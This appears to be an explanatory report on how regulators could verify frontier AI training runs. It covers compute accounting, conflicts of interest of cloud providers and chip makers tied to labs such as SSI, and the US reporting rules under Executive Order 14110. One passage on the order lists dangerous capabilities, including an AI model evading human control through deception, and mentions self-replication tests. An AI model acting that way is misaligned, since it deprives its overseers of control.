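# Verifying frontier AI training runs without relying on conflicted cloud providers

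## Who can see a training run, and why the cloud provider may not be neutral

A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its outputs. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Several governments attach legal duties to runs above a given size, so they need to know when such a run happens and how large it is. Usually only the developer knows this. Verification means checking the developer's account against evidence that the developer does not control.

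The companies that rent computers to AI developers hold much of that evidence. Some of them also own shares in those developers or build competing models, so they have an interest in what a regulator learns. The problem is worst where outsiders have no product to examine. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is the closest real example of a non-releasing lab, meaning one that trains large models but offers no product, public access or published weights (parameters).

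### What a training run consists of

Researchers begin with small experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The main run, called pre-training, starts with arbitrary parameter values. The chips process a batch of examples, usually text, compare the model's predictions with what came next, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many thousands of times. Afterwards the developer refines the model on smaller data sets and may then put it to use, which engineers call inference.

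No single chip could finish pre-training in a reasonable time, so developers use a cluster, which is many AI chips on a network fast enough for them to work on one computation. The size of a run is its total number of FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, typically a multiplication or an addition. A 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give a sense of what that number means in hardware. They estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, if the chips achieve 34 percent of their peak speed. The peak is roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total comes to

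60,000 × 10^15 × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The estimate is therefore somewhat generous, and about 38,000 chips would reach the threshold in the same time. Either way, only a few customers in the world rent this many chips.

Four parties can observe a frontier training run. The lab has the code, data, logs and finished parameters, but its account is the one that needs checking. The compute provider owns or operates clusters and gives AI developers access to them. It knows who rents its machines, how many and for how long, and can measure how heavily they are used. The chip maker knows how many chips it shipped and to whom, but normally learns little about their later use. Relying on any signed statement a chip produces about its own activity still requires trusting the maker. The data center operator, sometimes a separate company, supplies the building, power and cooling. It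 can tell from the electricity meter that a large cluster is running, but little about what the cluster is doing.

One company can hold several of these positions at once. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), rents them out through Google Cloud, and trains the Gemini models.

### The provider as a regulatory intermediary

In March 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use compute providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. At the time, regulators relied heavily on what AI companies chose to report about themselves, and the companies had growing incentives to obscure the facts. Governments had already dealt with this problem in other industries by giving duties to private intermediaries. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transfers, and airlines must check passengers and refuse some of them. Compute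 providers looked well suited to a similar role because they are far fewer than banks, each typically serves several AI firms, and nearly all customers can be ruled out by the size of their rentals alone.

The proposal gives the cloud provider four roles. As a *securer*, it protects models and data from theft. As a *record keeper*, it retains information about customers and how they use its machines, most of which it already collects for billing. As a *verifier*, it checks that information against what the customer has declared. For example, if a developer says it trained several small models and no large one, the provider checks whether the pattern of use fits. As an *enforcer*, it can refuse, limit or cut off computing power, for example until the developer shows that it has notified the government of a planned run.

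Under this scheme, the provider would keep most customer information to itself and share it with the state when the law required it or when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, though regulators might demand advance reports of very large runs. Heim and colleagues offered this as a conceptual model, not a finished policy. The US Department of Commerce had by then proposed a narrower rule requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers.

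How well the scheme could work depends on what a provider can see. Heim and colleagues interviewed compute providers, read the privacy policies of large and small ones, and sorted the available data roughly as follows.

| Data | Examples | What a provider can learn | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Yes, in large part |
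| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Whether many machines share one task | Yes, probably with a loss of speed |
| Single machine | Activity of chip cores and memory | How much work the chips did | Yes, probably with a loss of speed |
| Code and data | Program, training data, settings | What the model is and what it learned from | Providers do not normally see it |

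Billing data is the most reliable of these. Multiplying chips by hours gives an upper limit on the size of any run the customer could have carried out on those machines. Compute accounting, which estimates how much computation a customer used, starts from that limit. But the limit does not show how the customer used the chips, which might have trained one large model or ten small ones, or answered users' questions.

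To tell these apart, a provider would look at how the machines behave. In 2024 a frontier training run was recognizable because tens of thousands of chips ran under a fairly steady load, communicated with each other in regular patterns, and exchanged little traffic with the outside world. Computer scientists have trained programs to recognize types of workload from such signals, in one case with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues are cautious about that figure because the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware, and because even a 5 percent error rate could be too high when an error means falsely accusing a customer to a regulator. A customer with a reason to hide a training run would also deliberately change the pattern.

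Without the customer's code or data, a provider cannot establish which data went into a model, what architecture the model has, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Contracts generally bar providers from looking, except to maintain the cluster or obey a legal order. Providers also cannot see what runs on other companies' machines, so a lab could carry out the first half of a run with one provider and the second half with another, and each would accurately record a run below the threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share some information with each other and monitor the rate of computation as well as the total, since a customer working at frontier speed deserves attention even if it leaves early.

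### Shareholder, rival and seller

Compute providers often have a stake in their customers' business, whereas a bank that reports a suspicious transfer usually does not. Heim and colleagues anticipated this conflict of interest. Their definition of a compute provider includes companies that use their clusters only for themselves, so a technology company could not escape the rules by labeling its training as internal. Where provider and developer are the same firm or close partners, they see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain from fast progress. They recommend more outside scrutiny of such pairs, protection for whistleblowers, and eventually rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, perhaps as a condition of an operating license. Antitrust law might also limit the closest partnerships.

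These remedies are sensible, but an examiner needs other evidence to check a provider's account. If the provider is the only outside source on the lab, the examiner can compare its records only with the lab's own.

The best evidence on what such partnerships contain comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over documents on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. A year later it published its staff's findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff redacted many names and details, made no finding of illegal conduct, and examined competition rather than the monitoring of training runs. Two commissioners partly dissented (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew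 N. Ferguson*). The report still provides enough detail to identify three separate conflicts of interest that the phrase "close ties" does not distinguish.

Some cloud providers own stakes in the AI labs they serve. According to public figures collected by FTC staff, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The cloud partners received substantial equity and certain rights to share in revenue. Their control rights varied. At least one partnership entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions, and Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024. A shareholder loses money if a report leads to a delayed model, a costly legal duty or a public scandal, so it has a reason to hide a run, or at least to interpret ambiguous records in a way that keeps the lab under the threshold.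 Its investment also gives it knowledge that an ordinary cloud provider would lack, so the provider best able to inform a regulator may also have the most to lose from reporting.

**The provider as rival.** All three cloud companies in the study also develop their own models, which tempts them to exploit what they learn. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another document described the partnership as a "bridge" until the company's own model became competitive, and in a third, a respondent wrote of the risk that cloud partners might be "cloning" their partners' research. One respondent called engineers on assignment inside the other company "the primary vehicle" for transferring technical knowledge.

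A cloud provider that competes with a lab might be eager to report the lab's violations, but it would have to follow the same rules in its own training runs, and a precedent for strict enforcement could hurt it more than the report helped. It might also report selectively, leaving out details about its own runs that it would report about a competitor's. A more practical difficulty is that verifying anything beyond total computation requires finer measurements or even code, which a lab has good commercial reasons to withhold from a company that could copy its methods, so rivalry can limit verification even when both companies are honest.

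**The provider as seller.** AI developers in the FTC staff study had promised to spend a large part of the investment they received on the investor's own cloud services, which FTC staff call "circular spending". Public reports put Anthropic's commitments at $4 billion or more to Amazon and $3 billion or more to Google. The sums have since grown. Google Cloud (2025) announced in October that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars. A seller in this position can overlook things for its customer without lying. It can ask for no declaration, accept a thin explanation, or choose not to build the tools that would detect an undeclared run.

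This dependence has limits. One cloud company noted in its internal documents that it could resell its partner's machines, or use them itself, if the partner failed to pay. A provider can withstand losing a customer when chips are scarce. Microsoft and Amazon described such a shortage in 2024. A provider with spare capacity and a large debt on its buildings would have more reason to keep quiet.

A conflicted provider, meaning one that invests in the lab it serves or competes with it, may still tell the truth. The public version of the FTC's study contains no case of a cloud company misreporting a training run to a government, though no US rule at the time required providers to report on training by domestic customers. Billing also offers some protection, because a false report on chip-hours would contradict the invoices and require the help of several people. A company that trains on its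 own machines sends no invoice, so this protection doesn't apply. The documents do show that the incentives are large and push in different directions, so a single safeguard is unlikely to deal with all of them. A ban on shareholding, for example, would not change the incentives of a provider that competes with the lab or sells it computing.

### SSI's suppliers and investors

SSI's known suppliers combine these roles. In April 2025, Google Cloud announced that SSI would use its TPUs, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AI startup Safe Superintelligence to use Google's TPU chips for research* (2025). A few days later, Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the chip maker Nvidia had both invested in SSI, then valued at $32 billion. Reuters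 could not determine the terms, and all three companies declined to comment. Two other sources said that SSI was then doing its research mainly on TPUs.

Nvidia and SSI made their connection official on July 27, 2026, when they jointly announced a "substantial" Nvidia investment in SSI and said that access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems would raise SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude (NVIDIA, 2026). *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI planned the tenfold increase within 12 months because its research had become worth scaling. The lab still had no product or revenue. The companies did not disclose the size of the investment, but *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (Evertiq, 2026) put it at $5 billion.

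A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised a total of $7 billion and might be about to show its first product. Outsiders could test a released product, but they could not learn from it how much computation went into the model or what else the lab had trained. SSI's arrangements are not unusual for a young lab. Nvidia has also invested in Thinking Machines Lab and agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of systems for it, and Google Cloud supplies the same lab with Nvidia chips (Google Cloud, 2026).

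Alphabet competes with SSI and sells to it and, if the Reuters source was right, also owns shares in it. The July 2026 announcement names four venture capital firms among SSI's investors but not Alphabet, although it does not present the list as complete.

Nvidia, by contrast, has both a stake in SSI and a large order to protect, and the two companies will work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms. To decide whether to invest, Nvidia obtained what the announcement calls "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. As a private supplier, it owes the public no account of what it learned. Nvidia also may not have the usage records. The two companies did not name the firm that will own and run the new machines, and that firm would hold the bills and the measurements.

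They also did not say how much computing power SSI started with, so a regulator cannot convert "tenfold" into FLOP or compare it with a legal threshold. Google could supply part of the answer from its records of TPU use, and the operator of the Vera Rubin systems could supply another part. Even if both companies cooperated fully, the regulator might still not know whether SSI had rented machines from anyone else.

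## What independent verification has to establish

A regulator who cannot tell whether SSI rented machines elsewhere cannot be sure that a report is complete, meaning that it covers all the computing power the lab used. Completeness is one of five things people may mean by verifying a training run, and it is easy to confuse evidence of one with evidence of another.

SSI's chip count is not public, so a hypothetical lab shows the differences more clearly. It rents 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips from one cloud provider for 90 days. It has no revenue, no customers and no released model, which makes it a hard test for any verification design. The lab tells a regulator that it trained one model and stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Before relying on that statement, the regulator might need to establish five claims:

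1. Existence: a training run took place.
2. Size: the run used the stated number of FLOP.
3. Kind: the chips were training a model, not running one or doing something else, such as a scientific simulation.
4. Product and safeguards: the run produced this model, from this data, with these tests and protections.
5. Completeness: the lab used no other computing power that it should have reported.

Suppose the lab shows an inspector a file containing a finished model with 600 billion parameters. The file is evidence that a training run took place, but it would be the same size whether the model learned from 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) or from 29 trillion. Training on 10 trillion tokens would have taken about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while training on 29 trillion would have taken about 1.04 × 10^26, which is above it.

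A power meter at the data center would be better evidence of the run's size because it could show that the chips were busy for three months, but it would not show what kind of work they did. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that devices measuring the chips' energy use and communication cannot verify the computation itself.

Proving that the lab trained the model it declared would not settle whether the model's safeguards are adequate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) distinguishes the accuracy of a declaration from compliance with the rules. A lab might truthfully declare training data that contains forbidden biological sequences, or a model that never received a required approval. Testing the finished model reveals some of its abilities but little of its history. If the model helps with a dangerous request,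 the tester may not know whether its safeguards were always too weak or whether someone removed them through further training.

Completeness is harder to establish than the rest because it is a claim about what did not happen. Baker and colleagues divide it into two checks. The verifier must confirm that the prover, the party being checked, made no undeclared use of its known clusters, and that it has no hidden ones. The hypothetical lab's cloud provider could help with the first check but not the second.

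An honest, accurate figure can also be incomplete. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the EU's AI Act explain how developers should count the computation behind a model. Developers may leave out exploratory research, failed experiments with artificial data, and the training of some auxiliary models. If the hypothetical lab spent 30 of its 90 days on such research and 60 on the main run, its cluster might perform 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP in total, while the lab correctly reported 7 × 10^25. An outsider could not tell whether the missing third went to research or to secretly training a second model. An examiner would need a compute ledger, which is the lab's own record assigning each chip-hour to a workload, and some reason to trust it.

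Not every rule requires all five claims. A duty to report large runs, for example, does not depend on the model's safeguards. But a lab with something to hide will look for the weakest check, so Baker and colleagues judge a verification system to be roughly as strong as its weakest part. They note one exception, in which a lab could do half of a forbidden run in unrecorded hours on a known cluster and half on a hidden one, staying under the limit in each place. Setting the limit for each check at half the legal threshold would close that gap.

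### Compute accounting

The size of a run is the claim that lends itself best to arithmetic. Compute accounting estimates it from four quantities:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

Peak speed is the number of FLOP per second a chip could perform under ideal conditions. Utilization is the share of that peak the chips actually achieve. It stays well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 percent.

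The European Commission uses a peak of 989 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second for an H100. At 34 percent utilization, one chip performs 2.61 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. Reaching the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in that time takes about 38,000 chips, which is consistent with the rougher estimate above.

Heim and colleagues do not state the peak speed behind their figure of 60,000, but it fits the formula if each chip peaks at about 630 teraFLOP per second, roughly a third below the Commission's value. They may have assumed a slower version of the chip, or allowed for idle and broken machines. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows that the result is sensitive to each.

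| Assumption | H100 chips needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 989 teraFLOP per second, 34 percent utilization, 90 days | 38,000 |
| Peak speed of 630 teraFLOP per second | 60,000 |
| Utilization of 20 percent | 65,000 |
| Utilization of 60 percent | 22,000 |
| 60 days | 57,000 |
| 8-bit numbers, at twice the peak speed | 19,000 |

The last row reflects a choice the lab makes in its software. Chips calculate faster when they use less precise numbers, and Erben and colleagues report that going from 16 to 8 bits typically doubles the peak speed. The Commission counts every operation the same regardless of precision. A lab that switched from 16 to 8 bits could therefore cross a threshold with half the chips, and its rental bill would not show the switch.

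With 40,000 chips running for 90 days, the hypothetical lab would perform 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP at 34 percent utilization, just over the threshold, and 9.8 × 10^25 at 32 percent, just under it. The provider's bills show the number of chips and the hours but not the utilization, so they can't settle which side of the threshold the lab is on. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, which at 34 percent utilization would allow anything from about 7.3 × 10^25 to 1.36 × 10^26, so an honest lab's estimate could fall on either side. The margin matters less under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which this cluster would pass in under nine days.

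Billing records put an upper bound on the compute used by any single run, and that bound alone can settle some cases. No run can exceed the cluster's total, because each operation belongs to at most one run. An examiner should calculate the total assuming 100 percent utilization and the faster 8-bit format, since a lower assumption might understate the compute used. A customer with fewer than about 6,500 H100s for 90 days could not have reached 10^26 FLOP on those machines, whatever methods it used. The hypothetical lab's ceiling is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a reportable run was possible, but the bound cannot show that one occurred.

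A verifier can also estimate the size from the model. Training a typical language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter in use for each token of training text. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues obtain 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from this rule and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. At 34 percent utilization, the 16,384 H100s Meta used would take about 80 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the usual length of such runs.

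If the hypothetical lab declared 600 billion parameters and 29 trillion tokens, the rule would give 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the estimate from its hardware. This agreement makes an honest mistake less likely, but the lab could still be lying consistently, because it supplies the parameters, the tokens and the utilization. Erben and colleagues warn that the two methods can also differ by a factor of two without any deceit, and they suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance.

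### Four tests of independence

At least some of the numbers therefore have to come from someone the lab does not control. Baker and colleagues leave open which organizations should do the checking. They point out that in nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly.

To judge any verifier's independence, it helps to ask who pays it, who appoints it and can dismiss it, who controls its access, and who can stop it from publishing.

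A checker that depends on the lab's fees has a reason to soften its findings. Paying it from a public fund would not be enough if the lab could still choose the most lenient candidate or replace a strict one. Even a well-funded checker that the lab cannot replace learns only what the lab's staff choose to show it, unless it can pick the machines, dates and documents itself. A right to remove trade secrets from the published report is much narrower than a right to block a finding, although the lab may try to use it for that purpose.

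The FTC's study of cloud partnerships does fairly well on these tests. It was publicly funded, the companies could not choose or dismiss the staff, and the agency could legally compel them to answer. Its weaknesses were the redactions and its limited access, since it saw only what the companies submitted.

An ordinary cloud provider has conflicts of interest even if it owns no shares in the lab and builds no models. The lab selects it, pays it and can take its business elsewhere, and confidentiality terms restrict what it may disclose. Regulators are still drawn to providers because providers operate the machines and so have access to them. For the same reason, it would be wasteful to reject providers' records without first checking what those records can help verify.

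### Whether a conflicted provider's records can count

The argument against relying on conflicted providers has four premises. First, the provider gains or loses depending on what the regulator learns about the lab. Second, the stakes are high enough to affect what the provider reports. Third, it can distort the report with little risk of discovery. Fourth, the regulator has no other evidence that would expose the distortion. If all four hold, the provider's report gives the regulator almost no assurance beyond the lab's own claims.

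The financial stake is well documented for the largest partnerships. FTC staff found that, besides giving the cloud partner shares and revenue rights, the agreements left open a full takeover of the lab. Some also restricted the lab's dealings with other providers. OpenAI named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the companies reaffirmed this in 2023. An exclusive provider's records should be closest to complete, since the lab does its computing nowhere else, but that provider also has the most to lose from verification. Spreading the work over several neutral companies reduces the conflict but makes it harder to establish that the records are complete.

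It is less certain that a stake changes what a provider reports, and the direction of any change depends on the kind of stake, since a rival may be willing to inform on a lab when a shareholder is not. In general, evidence deserves more trust when it goes against the interest of the party giving it. If a shareholder reports that a lab it has invested in crossed the threshold, the regulator has good reason to believe it, but the shareholder's silence proves little. A rival's claim that the lab crossed the threshold needs checking, though its claim that the lab stayed below carries some weight. When one company is both shareholder and rival, as Alphabet may be for SSI, the regulator cannot easily tell which way to correct for bias.

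A provider could distort some types of records more easily than others. US courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, but make an exception for routine business records. *Business Records*, a section of a legal reference work, explains that most businesses cannot operate for long without accurate records. The drafters of the federal rule cited systematic checking, habits of precision and the company's own reliance on the entries as reasons to trust such records.

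Casebriefs' *Palmer v. Hoffman* summarizes a 1943 case in which a railroad wanted to introduce a statement about a crossing accident from its engineer, who had since died. The Supreme Court ruled that the business records exception does not cover accident reports that a company prepares for litigation, even if it prepares them routinely. By analogy, a provider's billing log of chip-hours deserves more weight than a letter it writes to a regulator about what its customer was doing. The analogy is loose, because a record can be admissible in court and still be false.

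Close partnerships also weaken the usual reasons to trust a bill. Billing errors tend to be noticed because customers object to being overcharged and sellers lose money when they undercharge. When a lab pays its investor with the investor's own money, both sides may care less about the exact amount. Some labs in the FTC study also received discounts well above certain publicly advertised ones. The price paid is a poor guide to how much computing the lab used, so an examiner should ask for the number of chip-hours.

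Legal penalties give some further protection. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. This should discourage employees from altering logs, but it does much less to prevent silence where no law requires a report, or generous interpretations of ambiguous records.

A regulator can do more about the lack of other evidence than about the other premises. Erben and colleagues caution that cloud data may be less useful when the provider and the lab are closely integrated, since its main advantage is that it does not come from the lab. An examiner can restore some of that value by comparing the provider's logs with an electricity company's bills or a chip maker's delivery records. The examiner also needs to check the sources of those records for conflicts of interest. Nvidia's delivery records would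 be a weaker test in SSI's case because Nvidia is also an investor in SSI.

A conflicted provider's records are usable as one input if the provider created them for billing before the inquiry began, the examiner gets the original entries, and a record from a company with no stake in either party agrees with them. For the hypothetical lab, such records could establish that it had 40,000 chips for 90 days and set an upper limit on the size of any run it carried out there. The regulator would still need other evidence of how heavily the chips were used, what they were doing, and whether the lab had a second provider.

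## Developer reporting under Executive Order 14110

The lab is the only party certain to know every place where it did its computing, so a government can require it to report its training runs and punish it for lying or staying silent. The United States tried this once at the federal level. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies training the largest AI models. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had made the reporting requirement a permanent rule.

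The order required companies to report large training runs once they planned them, whether or not they intended to release the model. That makes it a useful precedent for labs like SSI. Its main weakness was that it assigned nobody to check what companies reported.

### What the order asked of developers

Section 4.2 of the order applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent users from exploiting these abilities.

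Nobody can be sure before training which dangerous abilities a model will have, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The count included integer as well as floating-point operations, so a company could not stay under the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

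Companies had to report on three subjects:

- any current or planned work to train such a model, including how the company protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and who possessed the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done to improve them.

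Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued testing guidance, the third item covered any tests the company had conducted on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons and self-replication. The wording seems to require companies to report tests but not to run them, so a lab that had tested nothing would have had little to report under this item.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. It defined such a cluster as machines in a single data center, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Cloud companies and labs with their own machines would have filed most of these reports. The order did not require the reports to name the cluster's users.

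The legal basis for the order's reporting requirements was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Section 705 of the Act allows the president to demand reports and records, inspect a company's books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The government therefore already had the power to inspect AI labs, but section 4.2 of the order used only the power to demand information.

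### The January 2024 survey

The order gave Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports from developers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. The survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models, according to the later proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024).

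That same week, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey as requiring companies to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and to share their safety data, as quoted in *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. A single survey could only record what each company had done or was planning when it answered, so it could not ensure that the government heard about every new model. The Bureau of Industry and Security called it a "pilot survey" when announcing the proposed rule in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

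Very little else is public. BIS named no recipients and published no results in either document. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, Commerce had received responses from both major AI developers and compute providers. Some companies are both, so this does not show that BIS surveyed any company for its role as a cloud provider. In September 2024 BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold. The responses were therefore probably more about plans, hardware and security than about finished runs above 10^26 operations.

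The Act also prohibits the government from publishing such answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. Outsiders cannot judge whether the companies answered truthfully or left anything out.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed to replace the single survey with regular reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the rule might be the most significant US regulation of AI to date, despite its dry subject (Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). It would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, US organizations including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to report if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so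 within six months. The procedure had four steps:

1. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, the company emails BIS a list of the covered activities it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends questions on the subjects in the order, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit them. If BIS wants something clarified, the company has seven days, though it can ask for more.
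4. In later quarters with nothing to report, the company confirms this by email. It can stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

Bullock points out that BIS could also ask about other subjects, which gave it very wide powers to collect information. It could have requested a compute ledger, for example. Companies that failed to comply could have faced civil and criminal penalties, but BIS did not specify any amounts in its notice.

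The six-month window would usually have given BIS advance notice of a run, though less reliably if plans changed. If a lab had decided in late April to start a 90-day run on May 1, it would have missed the April notice, and BIS would first have heard of the run on July 15, with two weeks of training left. Answers to BIS's questions would not have been due until mid-August, after the run had finished. A lab that wanted to avoid early attention could also have claimed that its plans were not yet settled, which BIS would have had trouble disproving.

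BIS also changed the wording of the threshold, which could have affected which models developers had to report. The order counted all the computing power used to train a model, whereas the proposed rule counted the computing power in a "training run". Suppose a lab spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 on refining the same model. The model is above the order's threshold, but if the stages count as separate runs, neither is above the rule's. BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which could mean each stage separately or all of them together. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained that the definition was unclear and asked for a list of exempt activities (CCIA (2024)).

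BIS also changed the definition of a large cluster. It raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center, so a lab could not avoid reporting by spreading a closely connected cluster over several buildings. It kept the limit of 10^20 operations per second, which is high compared with the threshold for training runs. At the peak speed of 989 teraFLOP per second used earlier, a cluster would need about 101,000 H100 chips to reach that limit. At 34 percent utilization, it would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 34 days. A lab could do the same run in 90 days with 38,000 chips, and nobody would have to report the cluster. If BIS had counted the faster speed for 8-bit numbers, which its definition did not rule out, the limit would still have been about 51,000 chips.

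### The cloud providers' part

The same order told Commerce to propose a rule for cloud providers. Under section 4.2(c), a US provider would have had to report whenever a foreign customer used its machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and to identify the customer. Providers would also have had to obtain the same information from foreign companies that resold their services. A further provision required those resellers to verify their customers' identities.

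This rule rested on emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks and did not cover domestic customers. If a US lab rented from a US cloud company, only the lab would have reported the run to the government, while for a lab based abroad, the provider would have reported it but the lab usually would not. BIS would therefore rarely have had two accounts of the same run to compare under the two rules.

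The companion rule also depended on the provider's ability and willingness to notice a training run. The order's provisional definition covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and trained on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second in a single data center. A foreign customer who trained for longer on a smaller cluster would have fallen outside it.

### Who would have checked the reports

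The proposed rule would have made failing to report a large run a violation, and developers could have been prosecuted for false answers. Written answers would also have given later investigators specific claims to check, such as the planned size of a run or which company held the weights.

But BIS did not propose to test the companies' answers. Its correction procedure dealt with incomplete answers, and it assigned no one to compare complete ones with bills, power meters or computer logs. It planned no visits to data centers, although section 705 would have allowed them. The notice also contains no method for finding companies that should have reported but didn't.

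The hypothetical lab with 40,000 H100s might never have had to report anything to BIS. It expects its run to take 9.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the reporting threshold. Its chips have a combined peak of about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, or 7.9 × 10^19 with 8-bit numbers, so its provider would not have to report the cluster either, unless the chips belonged to a larger network. The quarterly confirmations apply only to companies that have already reported something. If the lab used its chips slightly more heavily than planned and crossed the threshold without reporting it, BIS would have received nothing, just as if the run had stayed below the threshold. If the lab did report a run above the threshold, BIS could ask for its chip count, utilization and compute ledger, but all of this information would come from the lab itself.

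The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, recognized this problem in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), its comment on the rule. It recommended a national registry of large collections of AI chips. Chip makers would report big sales, data centers would report the number and type of their chips, and developers would report which hardware they used for each covered run. BIS could then compare the three sets of reports. Cloud companies would also have to verify the identity of large domestic customers and ask what they planned to do, which would end the difference in treatment between US and foreign labs. Later, security features in the chips could provide a second check.

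These proposals would have addressed much of what the rule lacked. Chip makers and cloud companies also have conflicts of interest, as SSI's suppliers show, but hiding a run would require several companies to give matching false figures. The registry would help less with the hypothetical lab, because it would show that the lab had enough chips to cross the threshold but not how heavily it used them. The lab's cluster would also fall below the size limit that the Institute adopted from the order.

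The Institute also asked BIS to set up a confidential channel for employees to report to it directly. Engineers who have seen a training run know what it was. Such a channel costs little compared with a chip registry. It can't be the only check, since it works only if someone inside the lab knows of a problem and decides to report it.

### Objections to the reporting duty

Critics questioned whether the president could use the Defense Production Act this way. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called on BIS to withdraw the rule, arguing that it abused a wartime law. According to Bullock, the group believes the Act is for emergencies and does not justify peacetime demands with no direct connection to defense production. BIS also wanted reports with no end date, whereas the government had previously used section 705 mostly for one-time studies of particular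 industries, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994.

Bullock replied that nothing in the Act limits such surveys to a single occasion. Congress has also expanded the meaning of "national defense" over the years to include energy, critical infrastructure, homeland security and space. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. BIS argued that military suppliers would need advanced AI, so the government had to know which models existed, how reliable and secure they were, and whether enemies could misuse them.

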